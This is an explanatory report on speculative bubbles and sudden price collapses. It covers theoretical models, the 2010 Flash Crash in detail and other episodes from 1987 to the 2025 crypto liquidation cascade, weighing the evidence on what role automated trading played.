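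In a simplified example, news raises the price by 1 and each round of mistaken buying adds half as much as the round before, so the total rise is 2. If each round instead adds 1.1 times as much as the one before, the price accelerates away from fundamental value.

In the model, the feedback is weak when news is ordinary, such as an earnings report, because informed traders understand it and trade on it confidently. The feedback strengthens after what the historian Charles Kindleberger called a displacement, such as the arrival of railways or the internet. Even informed traders are then unsure what the change is worth, so they trade less and uninformed traders have more influence on the price. As the informed traders learn more, the feedback weakens and the bubble bursts. This bubble needs an outside event to start it, but the traders' own interaction causes the crash.

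The models make different assumptions about what traders know and what limits their trades.

| Model | What traders know about one another | Short selling | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and Kreps | Each group knows the other's beliefs and rejects them | Banned | Each group can buy all the shares |
| Abreu and Brunnermeier | Professionals know the others' strategy but not when they noticed the bubble | Allowed up to a limit | Enough to burst the bubble together, but not alone |
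| De Long and colleagues | Speculators know how trend followers will react | Allowed | No fixed limit, but risk restrains speculators |
| Bastianello and Fontanier | Uninformed traders overlook that others also learn from prices | Allowed | No fixed limit, but uncertainty restrains informed traders |

### Did sophisticated investors ride real bubbles?

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the quarterly shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They looked at the 20% of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales, which were mostly technology companies. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, these stocks made up 31% of the managers' shareholdings, compared with 21% of the whole market. In the third quarter of 1999, the managers had raised these stocks' share of their holdings from 16% to 29%. The holdings data omit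 short positions, but the funds' returns indicate that these did not offset the bet on technology.

The managers' trades suggest that many of them knew technology stocks were overpriced, rather than simply believing in the boom. They tended to sell individual stocks before those stocks collapsed. On average they owned 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter. Their technology holdings beat comparable stocks by about 4.5% per quarter, while their other holdings showed no clear advantage. However, the record covers only twelve quarters, and the 4.5% is only marginally significant.

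Betting against the boom was risky. Tiger Management sold almost all its technology stocks in 1999, lost about a quarter of its fund's assets to withdrawals in the last three months of that year, and announced the fund's liquidation in March 2000, just as technology prices began to fall. Soros Fund Management raised its technology share from under 20% to about 60% in a single quarter and attracted new money, although it too suffered when the market turned. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, later said of his timing.

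This is good evidence that sophisticated investors rode the bubble, but it does not show that they could have stopped it, because the 53 managers held only about 0.3% of American shares. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) covers a wider group. It reports that institutions, including mutual funds and investment advisers, bought more of the new supply of technology stock than individuals did until March 2000. Institutions then sold heavily while individuals bought faster, as Abreu and Brunnermeier's model predicts.

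An older case is the South Sea bubble of 1720, when shares in a British trading company soared and collapsed. In *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, Temin and Voth (2004) use the daily trades of Hoare's Bank in London to argue that it bought the stock knowing it was overpriced. They estimate that the bank made over £28,000, at a time when £200 a year was a comfortable middle-class income. Two common explanations for such buying don't apply, because the bank was free to sell short and was not managing money for nervous clients.

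One bank's success does not show that riding a bubble is generally a good strategy. Isaac Newton sold his South Sea stock at a profit of £3,500, then bought back in and lost £20,000, according to an account by Kindleberger that Abreu and Brunnermeier repeat. Another investor, Thomas Guy, sold at an average of £420, about half the later peak, but Financial History (2018) reports that he still made a large profit.

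### A laboratory test

In *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget (2013) removed any doubt about the asset's value by telling participants it was worthless. Three people in a random order could each buy it and offer it to the next person at ten times the price. Each buyer risked one euro of their own, and an imaginary financier covered the rest. The buyer received ten euros if the next person bought the asset and nothing otherwise.

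The first price was a random power of ten, so participants could only partly infer their position from the price they saw. Someone offered the asset at 1 or 10 could not be last. If prices had no upper limit, the chance of being last at any higher price was 4/7. All the participants who were sure they were not last bought, as did 54% of those who might be last. Buying was a good gamble for those who might be last, because they had a 3/7 chance of having a successor and the successor had a 54% chance of buying, which made the average payout about 2.30 euros for a stake of one euro.

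In other sessions, Moinas and Pouget capped the price. Anyone offered the asset at the maximum knew they were last, so backward induction should have prevented every purchase. Only 3 of the 29 people offered the maximum price bought, but people further from the maximum bought much more often, including 77% of those offered a price of 1 or 10. Most participants could see that the last person should refuse, but they either did not apply that reasoning to their own decision or did not trust others to apply it. The 234 participants were students playing once for small stakes, although executive MBA students also speculated in a follow-up.

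### If traders can predict one another

The professional traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model already predict one another's strategies perfectly. They know how long each of the others will wait before selling after noticing the bubble, but not when the others noticed it. Trading programs that were better at predicting strategies would therefore not change the result, but programs that could tell what the others had noticed would make the bubble smaller.

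When the professionals burst the bubble, its share of the price is at most g − r multiplied by the time it takes for enough of them to notice. In the earlier example, this limit was 5% × 10 = 50%. If enough of them notice within one period, the limit is 5%, and if they all notice at once, there is no bubble. If enough fast programs notice within ten minutes, they can ride a bubble up to 10% of the price only if the price rises by about 1% a minute and somebody else is still willing to buy.

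Planning to sell at the same instant would not sustain the bubble either. Suppose all the professionals plan to sell at noon at 120, but the enthusiasts can absorb only 40% of their shares. The model fills orders at random, so each seller has a 40% chance of getting 120 and a 60% chance of getting 60, an average of 84. Anyone who sells a minute earlier gets 120. Each professional therefore wants to sell before the others, and the plan fails.

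An unexpected signal can make many professional traders sell together, even if it contains no information about value. If enough of them sell, a long-running bubble bursts. If too few sell, traders learn that the bubble is younger than they feared, and those who sold buy back in.

Speculators who can predict what less rational traders will do can make a bubble larger. In Bastianello and Fontanier's model, informed speculators remove the bubble immediately if they believe that everyone else is rational and the mispricing will soon disappear, but they buy more and enlarge it if they realise that others will keep mistaking price rises for news. In De Long and colleagues' model, speculators likewise drive the price to 72 only because they know what the trend followers will do next.

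## What caused the 2010 Flash Crash?

On 6 May 2010 the main American share indices fell by 5–6% in four and a half minutes and recovered most of that loss within half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points. No company or economic news arrived in those minutes that could explain the fall. Most of the trading was automated, and investigators later obtained records identifying the accounts behind every futures trade.

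### The afternoon of 6 May

The standard chronology comes from a joint staff report by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kirilenko and colleagues quote the report at length, and the report draws on an early version of their work. All times below are New York time.

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index, or about $55,000 at the time. Investors who own many shares can sell E-minis to hedge quickly, because if the market falls, their gain on the contracts offsets their loss on the shares.

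Traders were nervous from the morning because of worsening economic news from Europe. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting buy orders for E-minis had fallen from almost $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion as a hedge. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no minimum price or duration. The last time the company sold this many contracts, it combined manual trading with several programs, and the first 75,000 took more than five hours to sell.

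High-frequency traders, other intermediaries, long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the E-mini contracts at first. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also sold the equivalent shares or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the selling from the futures exchange in Chicago to the stock exchanges.

The steep fall began at about 2:41. High-frequency traders had built up a small holding, and as the price dropped they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, accepting whatever price the waiting buyers offered. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading because the same firms were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth.

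By 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the morning's level. A safeguard at CME Group, which runs the exchange, then paused trading for five seconds. It was designed to do this when a cascade of orders would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly 0.6%. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened with an auction at 2:45:33. The price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

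The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when trading paused, and it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery. The whole sale took about twenty minutes.

Many individual shares and funds were still falling when the E-mini began to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent, then was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the close but let those at less extreme prices stand, so an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back.

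### A collapse of liquidity

When a bubble bursts, the price falls from above fundamental value towards it and has no reason to rise again. The E-mini, by contrast, recovered from its sudden drop within half an hour. It still ended the day about 3% below its opening price, so the bad news from Europe seems to have had a lasting effect.

The market had run out of buy orders, as in the earlier example of the thin order book. Yet 5.1 million E-minis traded during the main session on 6 May, compared with a daily average of 2.4 million over the previous three days. A market can have high volume and little liquidity because volume counts completed trades, while liquidity depends on the orders still available to the next seller.

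Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang published a model of such a crash in 2008. In their model, being always ready to trade is costly, so market makers keep only enough capacity for ordinary imbalances between buyers and sellers. When a sudden excess of sell orders exceeds that capacity, the price has to drop far enough to attract other buyers, even though there is no bad news about the asset.

### The feedback loop in the selling program

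Selling a fixed share of volume is usually cautious, because a seller who accounts for less than a tenth of the trading in a busy market should not disturb it much. But this reasoning assumes that high volume means many people want to buy and hold. On 6 May, much of the volume came from firms that resold within seconds. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, describes how this hot-potato trading raised the volume and so made the program sell faster.

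Suppose 10,000 contracts trade every minute for reasons unrelated to the program. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so it sells 900 in its first minute. If investors buy these and keep them, total volume that minute is 10,900, and the program sells 981 in the next. Its own sales raise its target slightly, but the rate soon settles at 989 a minute.

If fast traders instead pass each contract around so that it trades five times in total, the first 900 sales add 4,500 to the volume. The program then sells 9% of 14,500, or 1,305. The table continues the calculation and adds a case in which each contract trades twelve times.

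| Minute | Sales if each contract trades once | Sales if it trades 5 times | Sales if it trades 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |

If each contract trades k times, every contract the program sells leads it to sell 0.09 × k more a minute later. With k = 5 this is 0.45, and the program's selling rate levels off at about 1,636 contracts a minute. If k is above about 11 (1/0.09), each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the rate rises until the program has nothing left to sell. If long-term investors will buy only 1,000 contracts a minute near the current price, the program's sales exceed their demand from the second minute in both of the right-hand columns, even though nobody has made a new decision to sell.

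The real program sold an average of about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause. If the whole sale took twenty minutes, it must have averaged roughly 6,000 a minute afterwards, yet the price rose because buyers had returned. The loop explains why the program sold faster, but fast selling lowered the price only while few people were willing to buy.

### What the trading accounts show

Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini trade in the main session from 3 to 6 May, using data that identified the accounts on both sides. They classed an account as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, its closing position averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its holdings during the day stayed within a much narrower band. They labelled the 16 intermediaries with the most trades "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". They used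 only the days before the crash to sort accounts, so an account's behaviour on 6 May could not remove it from either group.

"Fundamental" buyers and sellers ended a day with a net position of at least 15% of their trading volume that day. The "opportunistic" group contains the traders who fit no other category, including arbitrageurs.

| Type of trader | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
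|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market Makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

From 2:32 until the pause, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The sixteen high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Opportunistic traders bought most of the excess, probably because many could avoid the risk by selling shares at the same time.

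The researchers then compared changes in holdings with changes in price, second by second. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders bought about 32 contracts for each tick (a quarter of an index point) that the price rose in the same second, and they sold when it fell. Market makers did the reverse, selling about 14 contracts for each tick the price rose. During the crash, the high-frequency traders' pattern showed no significant change, but the market makers almost stopped trading against price moves within the same second and seem to have responded several seconds later. The market makers also kept what they had bought until after the pause, while the high-frequency traders were selling.

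High-frequency traders were especially active just before the price moved. On 6 May, they accounted for 26% of all aggressive sales at the best bid, but 39% of the last 100 contracts sold before the buy orders at that price ran out. This fits the theory that the fastest firms trade against orders that slower traders have not had time to cancel.

The often-cited conclusion that these firms worsened the crash but didn't trigger it comes from Kirilenko and colleagues' May 2011 draft. The 2017 published version is more cautious. It reports that the firms' behaviour did not change and that their sale of 2,000 contracts "coincided with" further large price declines. It draws no causal conclusions from its regressions, because prices and holdings affect each other. The records also omit orders that never led to a trade, so we can't tell from them who cancelled buy orders as the price fell.

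### Was the sale large enough?

In its statement on the regulators' findings, CME Group (2010) objected to the focus on one seller. It pointed out that the seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The program sold more than half of them while the price was rising. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, it accounted for less than 5% of sales.

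The figures fit the official chronology, but a share of volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when the volume includes the same contracts many times. The program's rule would also produce the 5% share if trading was speeding up. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, a program that sells 9% of the earlier minute's volume accounts for 4.5% of the current minute's, even though it is selling more contracts than before. The program sold 35,000 contracts before the pause, about as many as the gap between what fundamental sellers sold and what fundamental buyers bought. If it had not sold them and everyone else had acted the same way, long-term supply and demand would have roughly balanced.

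CME Group, which had a commercial interest in its market's reputation, had stronger grounds for doubting that the order was large enough to explain so deep a fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, used about 400,000 trades in American stocks to estimate how far large orders should move prices. Their method accounts for the greater number of bets that arrive each day in a busy market, which makes 5% of a day's volume a much larger order there than in a quiet one. It predicts that selling 75,000 E-minis would lower the price by 0.61%. The conventional assumption, that selling 1% of a market lowers its price by 1%, predicts a fall of 0.03%. The actual fall was 5.12%.

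Kyle and Obizhaeva expect orders this large several times a year, and most pass without a crash. They suspect that the 2010 order led to one because the selling was so fast. Their best parallel came before high-frequency trading, three days after the crash of October 1987, when a single large seller, whom the press named as George Soros, sold futures at the opening. The price fell by 22%, compared with a prediction of about 6%, and soon recovered. Two cases can't settle the cause, but the 1987 case makes it hard to argue that a flash crash requires fast machines on both sides of the trade.

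### Broken links between markets

Someone who wants to buy American shares can buy E-minis, SPY or the shares themselves, so when one market is short of buyers, arbitrage should bring in buyers from the others. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2018) present "suggestive evidence" that this arbitrage broke down, leaving the seller to rely on the few buyers in the E-mini market. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that, at the widest gap, E-minis were on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. He and Menkveld estimate that the mutual fund company suspected of helping to cause the crash lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling at such prices.

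The break in this link came too late to have started the E-mini's decline. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites an earlier version of the study that dates the break to about 2:44:27. By then the E-mini had been falling steeply for around three minutes. The missing link could still have deepened the last minute of the fall and slowed the return to normal prices.

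Aldrich and colleagues examined all the orders in the E-mini book, and those for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange, to the millisecond. Until the pause, orders for SPY kept responding to futures trades within seven or eight milliseconds, about as fast as the cables between Chicago and New Jersey allowed, so the connection was working when arbitrage failed. They conjecture that arbitrageurs had kept buying E-minis as the price fell and reached the limits set by their clearing firms, which guarantee their trades, so few had the capital left to take the obvious profit from the price gap.

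After the five-second pause, SPY orders did not show their normal response to futures trades until about 2:55. Aldrich and colleagues therefore question whether the pause alone caused the recovery. They also found that reports of SPY trades started arriving late just as the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and the recovery followed almost at once. Traders may have pulled out because they could no longer trust the reported prices, or the rush of trading may have slowed the reports down. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

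Broken links between trading venues better explain the extreme prices of individual shares. According to a review by CME Group, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture and other shares under its own rules, while orders went on to other venues that had fewer buyers and no equivalent rule. At some of these venues, only "stub quotes" remained, which are prices such as one cent that market makers post as a formality and never expect to trade at. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, likewise found that how widely a security's trading was spread across venues helped explain its extreme price moves.

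### Order-flow toxicity

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that order flow had been growing more "toxic" for hours before the crash, meaning that market makers were increasingly likely to be losing money to better-informed traders. Such losses eventually drive market makers out of the market. Their measure of toxicity, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and averages the imbalance between buying and selling in recent blocks. If impatient traders initiate 700 sales and 300 purchases in a block, its imbalance is 400/1,000, or 0.4. VPIN was abnormally high well before 2:32.

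Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). In their calculations, the measure peaked after the crash, and it predicted price swings mainly because it rises mechanically when trading is heavy. Easley and colleagues published a rejoinder, but the two sides never agreed on how to calculate the measure. The dispute matters more for early warnings of future crashes than for the history of this one, because the fall in waiting buy orders from $6 billion to $2.65 billion shows that liquidity was already declining before the sale began, whatever the reason.

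### Navinder Sarao's orders

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. They alleged that on 6 May his program had kept large sell orders a little above the market price, giving the impression that many people wanted to sell, and that this contributed to the crash. CME Group answered that it had already analysed the crash and concluded that the futures market did not cause it, but that it would look at any new information. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much his orders had contributed to the crash.

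Aldrich and colleagues found the imbalance that Sarao's program would have created. In the half hour before the crash, the order book held far more sell orders than usual, nearly all of them several steps away from the best price. To measure the effect of such orders, they compared order books with price changes over the following five seconds on 34 days in 2010 and 2011. An extra 2,400 sell orders at the levels Sarao typically used was associated with a price fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). In the crash, prices fell about 500 basis points. The estimated effect was not statistically significant when they left 6 May out of the sample, and several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances without a crash.

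These are averages from mostly ordinary trading, and the market might respond differently when traders are nervous. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that some programs watched the distant orders and withdrew because of them. But the government's case depends on such a chain of reactions, and nobody has shown that it happened.

### Were the trading programs to blame?

In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". That is fair, but some claims against the trading programs have stronger evidence than others.

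The case against automated traders is weakest on the claim that they started the crash by reacting to one another. A single investor's $4.1 billion hedge was an outside shock, although Aldrich and colleagues call the crash endogenous because no fundamental news explains it. People decided to make that sale and chose a program with no price limit to carry it out. The sale is the most likely trigger, but this is unproven because the steep fall began nine minutes after the program did, and investigators cannot replay the afternoon without the sale.

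There is much better evidence that automated trading amplified the shock. The price fell more than eight times as far as Kyle and Obizhaeva's method predicts from the size of the order, and the rule that tied sales to volume plausibly explains why the selling was so fast. The high-frequency traders could also have contributed while behaving as usual, because a firm that always sells for a few seconds into a falling price may cost other traders a tick on a calm day and far more when the book is almost empty. The 2,000 contracts these firms sold were nearly twice as many as all the buy orders left at 2:45:28, but only a small fraction of what the mutual fund company sold. No study has separated how much each contributed to the 5% fall.

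The high-frequency traders and market makers had no duty to stop the crash, and they could not have absorbed a gap of 34,000 contracts with the positions they normally held. Long-term investors had the money to stop it, but they had less than five minutes to notice the fall and decide whether it was a mistake. The 5% drop also gave them good reason to fear that the sellers knew something they didn't.

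## Have automated traders caused other sudden price collapses?

Trading programs probably deepened several other sudden price collapses, but most of these collapses followed an event outside the market. The six best-documented episodes besides May 2010 range from the stock market crash of 1987 to the cryptocurrency crash of 2025. They differ mainly in what the programs did after prices first fell.

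### Programs that sell because the price has fallen

In the 1980s many large American investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy, based on a computer model, of holding fewer shares as the market fell and more as it rose. In a simple version, the managers of a fund worth 100 want it never to drop below 80, so they keep three times the difference, 60, in shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund is worth 94. Three times the new difference is 42, but the fund has shares worth 54, so the managers sell 12. Another fall of 10% makes them sell a further 8.4. This is prudent for one fund, but if many funds follow the same strategy, their sales can cause the next fall in prices.

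The stock market decline of October 1987 began on 14 October with news of an unexpectedly large US trade deficit and of a bill to end tax benefits for takeovers. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reports that the S&P 500 lost over 9% that week and that, by Friday evening, portfolio insurers had sold less than their models prescribed. On Monday 19 October the Dow fell by 22.6%.

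The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for President Reagan, concluded that the news had set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. Other institutions foresaw these sales and sold first, which pushed prices down and made the insurers sell more. De Long and colleagues' speculators also trade ahead of others, but they buy before trend followers do. On the Monday, portfolio insurers made about 40% of all futures sales by anyone other than market makers.

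Regulators disagreed about how much this mattered. Carlson reports that the SEC saw several ways in which the insurers had harmed the market, while the Chicago Mercantile Exchange counted them as one of many sources of selling. The acting head of the CFTC denied that the trading records fitted a downward spiral. *Stock Market Crashes*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, blames the stock exchange's trading mechanisms, which could not handle the volume of orders. People also reacted to price moves without any help from computers. When Robert Shiller surveyed investors just after the crash, many said these moves had influenced them more than any news.

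The next day, share prices began to rise after the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in index futures and options, and fell again when trading resumed. That fits the feedback theory, but prices may also have risen because the suspension removed futures quotes that had been signalling further falls. A lasting rise came later that afternoon, after the Federal Reserve had promised to supply liquidity and many companies had announced share buybacks. Prices regained only part of the loss that week, so the collapse was not a flash crash.

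Cryptocurrency exchanges enforce a harsher version of the same rule. Many of their customers trade perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that let them take positions much larger than their deposits. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives the example of a position that loses $1,000, the trader's whole deposit, when the price falls by about 10%. To avoid a larger loss, the exchange's program closes such positions by selling, which can lower the price enough to push the next trader over the limit.

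On 10 October 2025, at 4:50 p.m. New York time, Donald Trump threatened China with new tariffs while traditional markets were closed, according to White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. Bitcoin fell by more than 14% from its high that day, to $104,783, and exchanges closed positions worth $19 billion, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Amberdata's *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counts only $9.89 billion. About 70% of that selling took place in the first 40 minutes after the announcement, including $3.2 billion in a single minute, 25 minutes after Trump's threat.

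Some exchanges then began to close winning positions as well, because the losing traders could no longer pay. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) estimates these closures at about $2.05 billion on one exchange, Hyperliquid. Such closures can drive out market makers. A firm that has sold futures to hedge its bitcoin loses that hedge while the price is falling, so it has good reason to stop trading. BitMEX, a rival exchange, blamed this feedback loop rather than the economic news for the crash, according to Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*.

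The announcement and the loop are compatible explanations. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the cascade's branching as "subcritical", meaning that each forced sale triggered fewer than one other on average. Such feedback amplifies a shock but cannot sustain itself. Bitcoin was back at about $115,000 within days, according to AMINA Bank's *Market Update* (2025).

### Funds with similar holdings

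On 7 and 8 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered record losses while the stock market as a whole barely moved. These funds bought shares they expected to do well and sold short an equal value of others, which was supposed to protect them from falls in the overall market.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of this kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best. The strategy lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August, then gained 5.92% on 10 August. Its typical daily swing the year before had been 0.52%. A fund with eight dollars of positions for every dollar of capital would have lost four times as much over the three days, about 27%. If its managers had then halved their positions to limit the damage, they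 would have missed half of the rebound.

Khandani and Lo propose that a large fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. It sold shares that similar funds also owned and bought back shares that they had also sold short, so those funds lost money on both. Some of them then cut their positions too. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) date the main wave of selling to the morning of 6 August and add that market makers began withdrawing capital on 8 August.

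The quick reversal suggests a forced sale rather than bad news about the companies, but the evidence is indirect and Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative. Their best clue that crowding was to blame is that the same simulated strategy was unharmed in August 1998, during a crisis among bond-trading hedge funds. By 2007, far more money was following such strategies. The simulated strategy's average daily return had dropped from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13%, and funds had borrowed more to make up for thinner profits. Automation mattered here because similar methods had led to similar holdings, though a person may well have made the first decision to sell.

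### A typing error

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the value into the quantity field, creating an order for $444 billion. *Final Notice* (2024), by Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, describes what followed. The trader's screen listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Other controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day.

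The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. An index of continental European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the drop lasted only a few minutes. While the algorithm was still selling, the bank searched newswires to find out why prices had moved. A sale of $1.4 billion across 13 countries seems small for a fall of that size, so other traders may also have sold or stopped trading. But order books were probably already thin that morning.

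### Two moves with no clear trigger

Between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury note fell from 2.02% to 1.86%. By 9:45 it was back at 1.99%. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so the price spiked by roughly 1.4% rather than collapsing. The move was still extraordinary for the world's most liquid government bond market.

Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, and yields had already fallen much more than such figures normally warrant. The U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies found no news or large order that could explain the later twelve minutes, and traders' overall holdings changed little. More than half of the volume came from firms that trade their own money almost entirely by program. These firms kept the gap between their buying and selling prices narrow but offered smaller quantities, while banks widened their gaps and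 for a time offered almost nothing for sale. The automated firms also led the aggressive buying as prices rose and the aggressive selling as they fell.

Of the recorded cases, this comes closest to a move that began among the traders themselves. However, the agencies' data did not include interest-rate options, swaps or dealers' trades with their customers, and some market participants suspected that dealers hedging options had driven yields down.

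Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound lost nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds and regained most of it within ten minutes. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) estimated from past trading that the recorded sell orders should have lowered the price by between 1% and 2.9%. The pound's 1.8% fall in the first 15 seconds is consistent with a large sell order, but the recorded orders cannot account for the rest of the drop.

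Traders hedging options added to the selling, as did stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale once the price reaches a set level. Staff on duty at that hour also knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions, according to BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017). An automatic pause in sterling futures may have made matters worse, because some market makers rely on futures prices to set their own.

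In *Flash Crash in an OTC Market*, Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018) found that during the sterling flash crash, banks' and other dealers' trading in contracts to exchange pounds for dollars at a later date fell below 1% of its normal volume. Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms took part in 98% of the remaining trading, and they mostly bought, though at low prices. More than a year later, the FCA acknowledged in *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* that there was still no precise answer to how the crash had started.

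| Episode | Trigger | Part played by automation | Largest move | Duration of the move | Source of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, October 1987 | Trade and tax news | Models told insurers to sell as prices fell | Dow down 22.6% | One day, after three days of decline | Central bank support and share buy-backs; partial |
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Probably one fund's forced sale | Similar methods led to similar holdings | Simulated strategy down 6.85% | Three days | Probably the end of forced selling |
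| US Treasuries, October 2014 | None found | Automated firms offered less and traded with the move | Price up about 1.4% | Six minutes | Unknown |
| Sterling, October 2016 | Unknown, perhaps a large order | Stop-loss orders and ill-suited algorithms | Pound down 9–10% | About 40 seconds | Buying by hedge funds and other non-dealers |
| European shares, May 2022 | Typing error | An algorithm carried out the sale | Index down 4% | Five minutes | Unclear; controls suspended most of the orders |
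| Cryptocurrencies, October 2025 | Tariff announcement | Exchanges' programs closed positions | Bitcoin down 14% | Most forced sales within 40 minutes | Buyers returned over several days; partial |

### Crashes that last less than two seconds

Much smaller and faster events are common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011, or about 14 a day across thousands of stocks. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. Johnson and colleagues saw these events as a sign of machines interacting too fast for people to take part.

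In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon traced many of these events to intermarket sweep orders, which American regulation lets traders fill on one exchange even when some better prices are available on others. The regulation protects only the best price on each exchange. Suppose exchange A has bids for 100 shares each at 59.90, 59.00 and 55.00, while exchange B has a bid for 100 shares at 59.80 and another for 1,000 at 59.70. A seller who sends B an order for the 100 shares at 59.80 may sell to every bidder on A, down to 55.00, although B's buyers would have paid 59.70. The trading record then shows an 8% fall, which one impatient seller caused alone. The count of 18,520 therefore does not measure how often programs reacted to one another.

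Records that identify the type of trader are more useful. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues used such data from the Nasdaq exchange in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (2018). On average, high-frequency traders bought during extreme falls and sold during extreme rises, and there was little evidence that they caused these moves. This held when a single stock moved sharply, but when several did so at once, the same firms took more liquidity than they supplied. A likely reason is that a firm can offset a loss on one stock with gains elsewhere, but not when everything it buys is falling.

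British evidence is also mixed. Schroeder and colleagues summarise two FCA studies of share trading. In one, high-frequency traders partly steadied prices by buying during sharp falls, while large investment banks sold heavily. The other looked at smaller price moves that soon reversed. High-frequency traders first traded against these moves, then joined them and made them worse.

### How often was there no outside trigger?

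Three of the six large episodes had a clear outside trigger: the news in 1987, the typing error in 2022 and the tariff announcement in 2025. The forced sale probably triggered the 2007 episode. Nobody has identified the trigger for the 2014 Treasury move or the 2016 fall in the pound, though one large order seems to have caused the pound's first drop. That leaves the Treasury move, in which the price rose, as the only strong candidate for a spontaneous episode.

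Investigators have also not attributed any well-documented collapse, in 2026 or earlier, to language models or reinforcement-learning traders. When another, much smaller wave of cryptocurrency liquidations came in early 2026, analysts pointed to falling precious metal prices and worries about AI investments.

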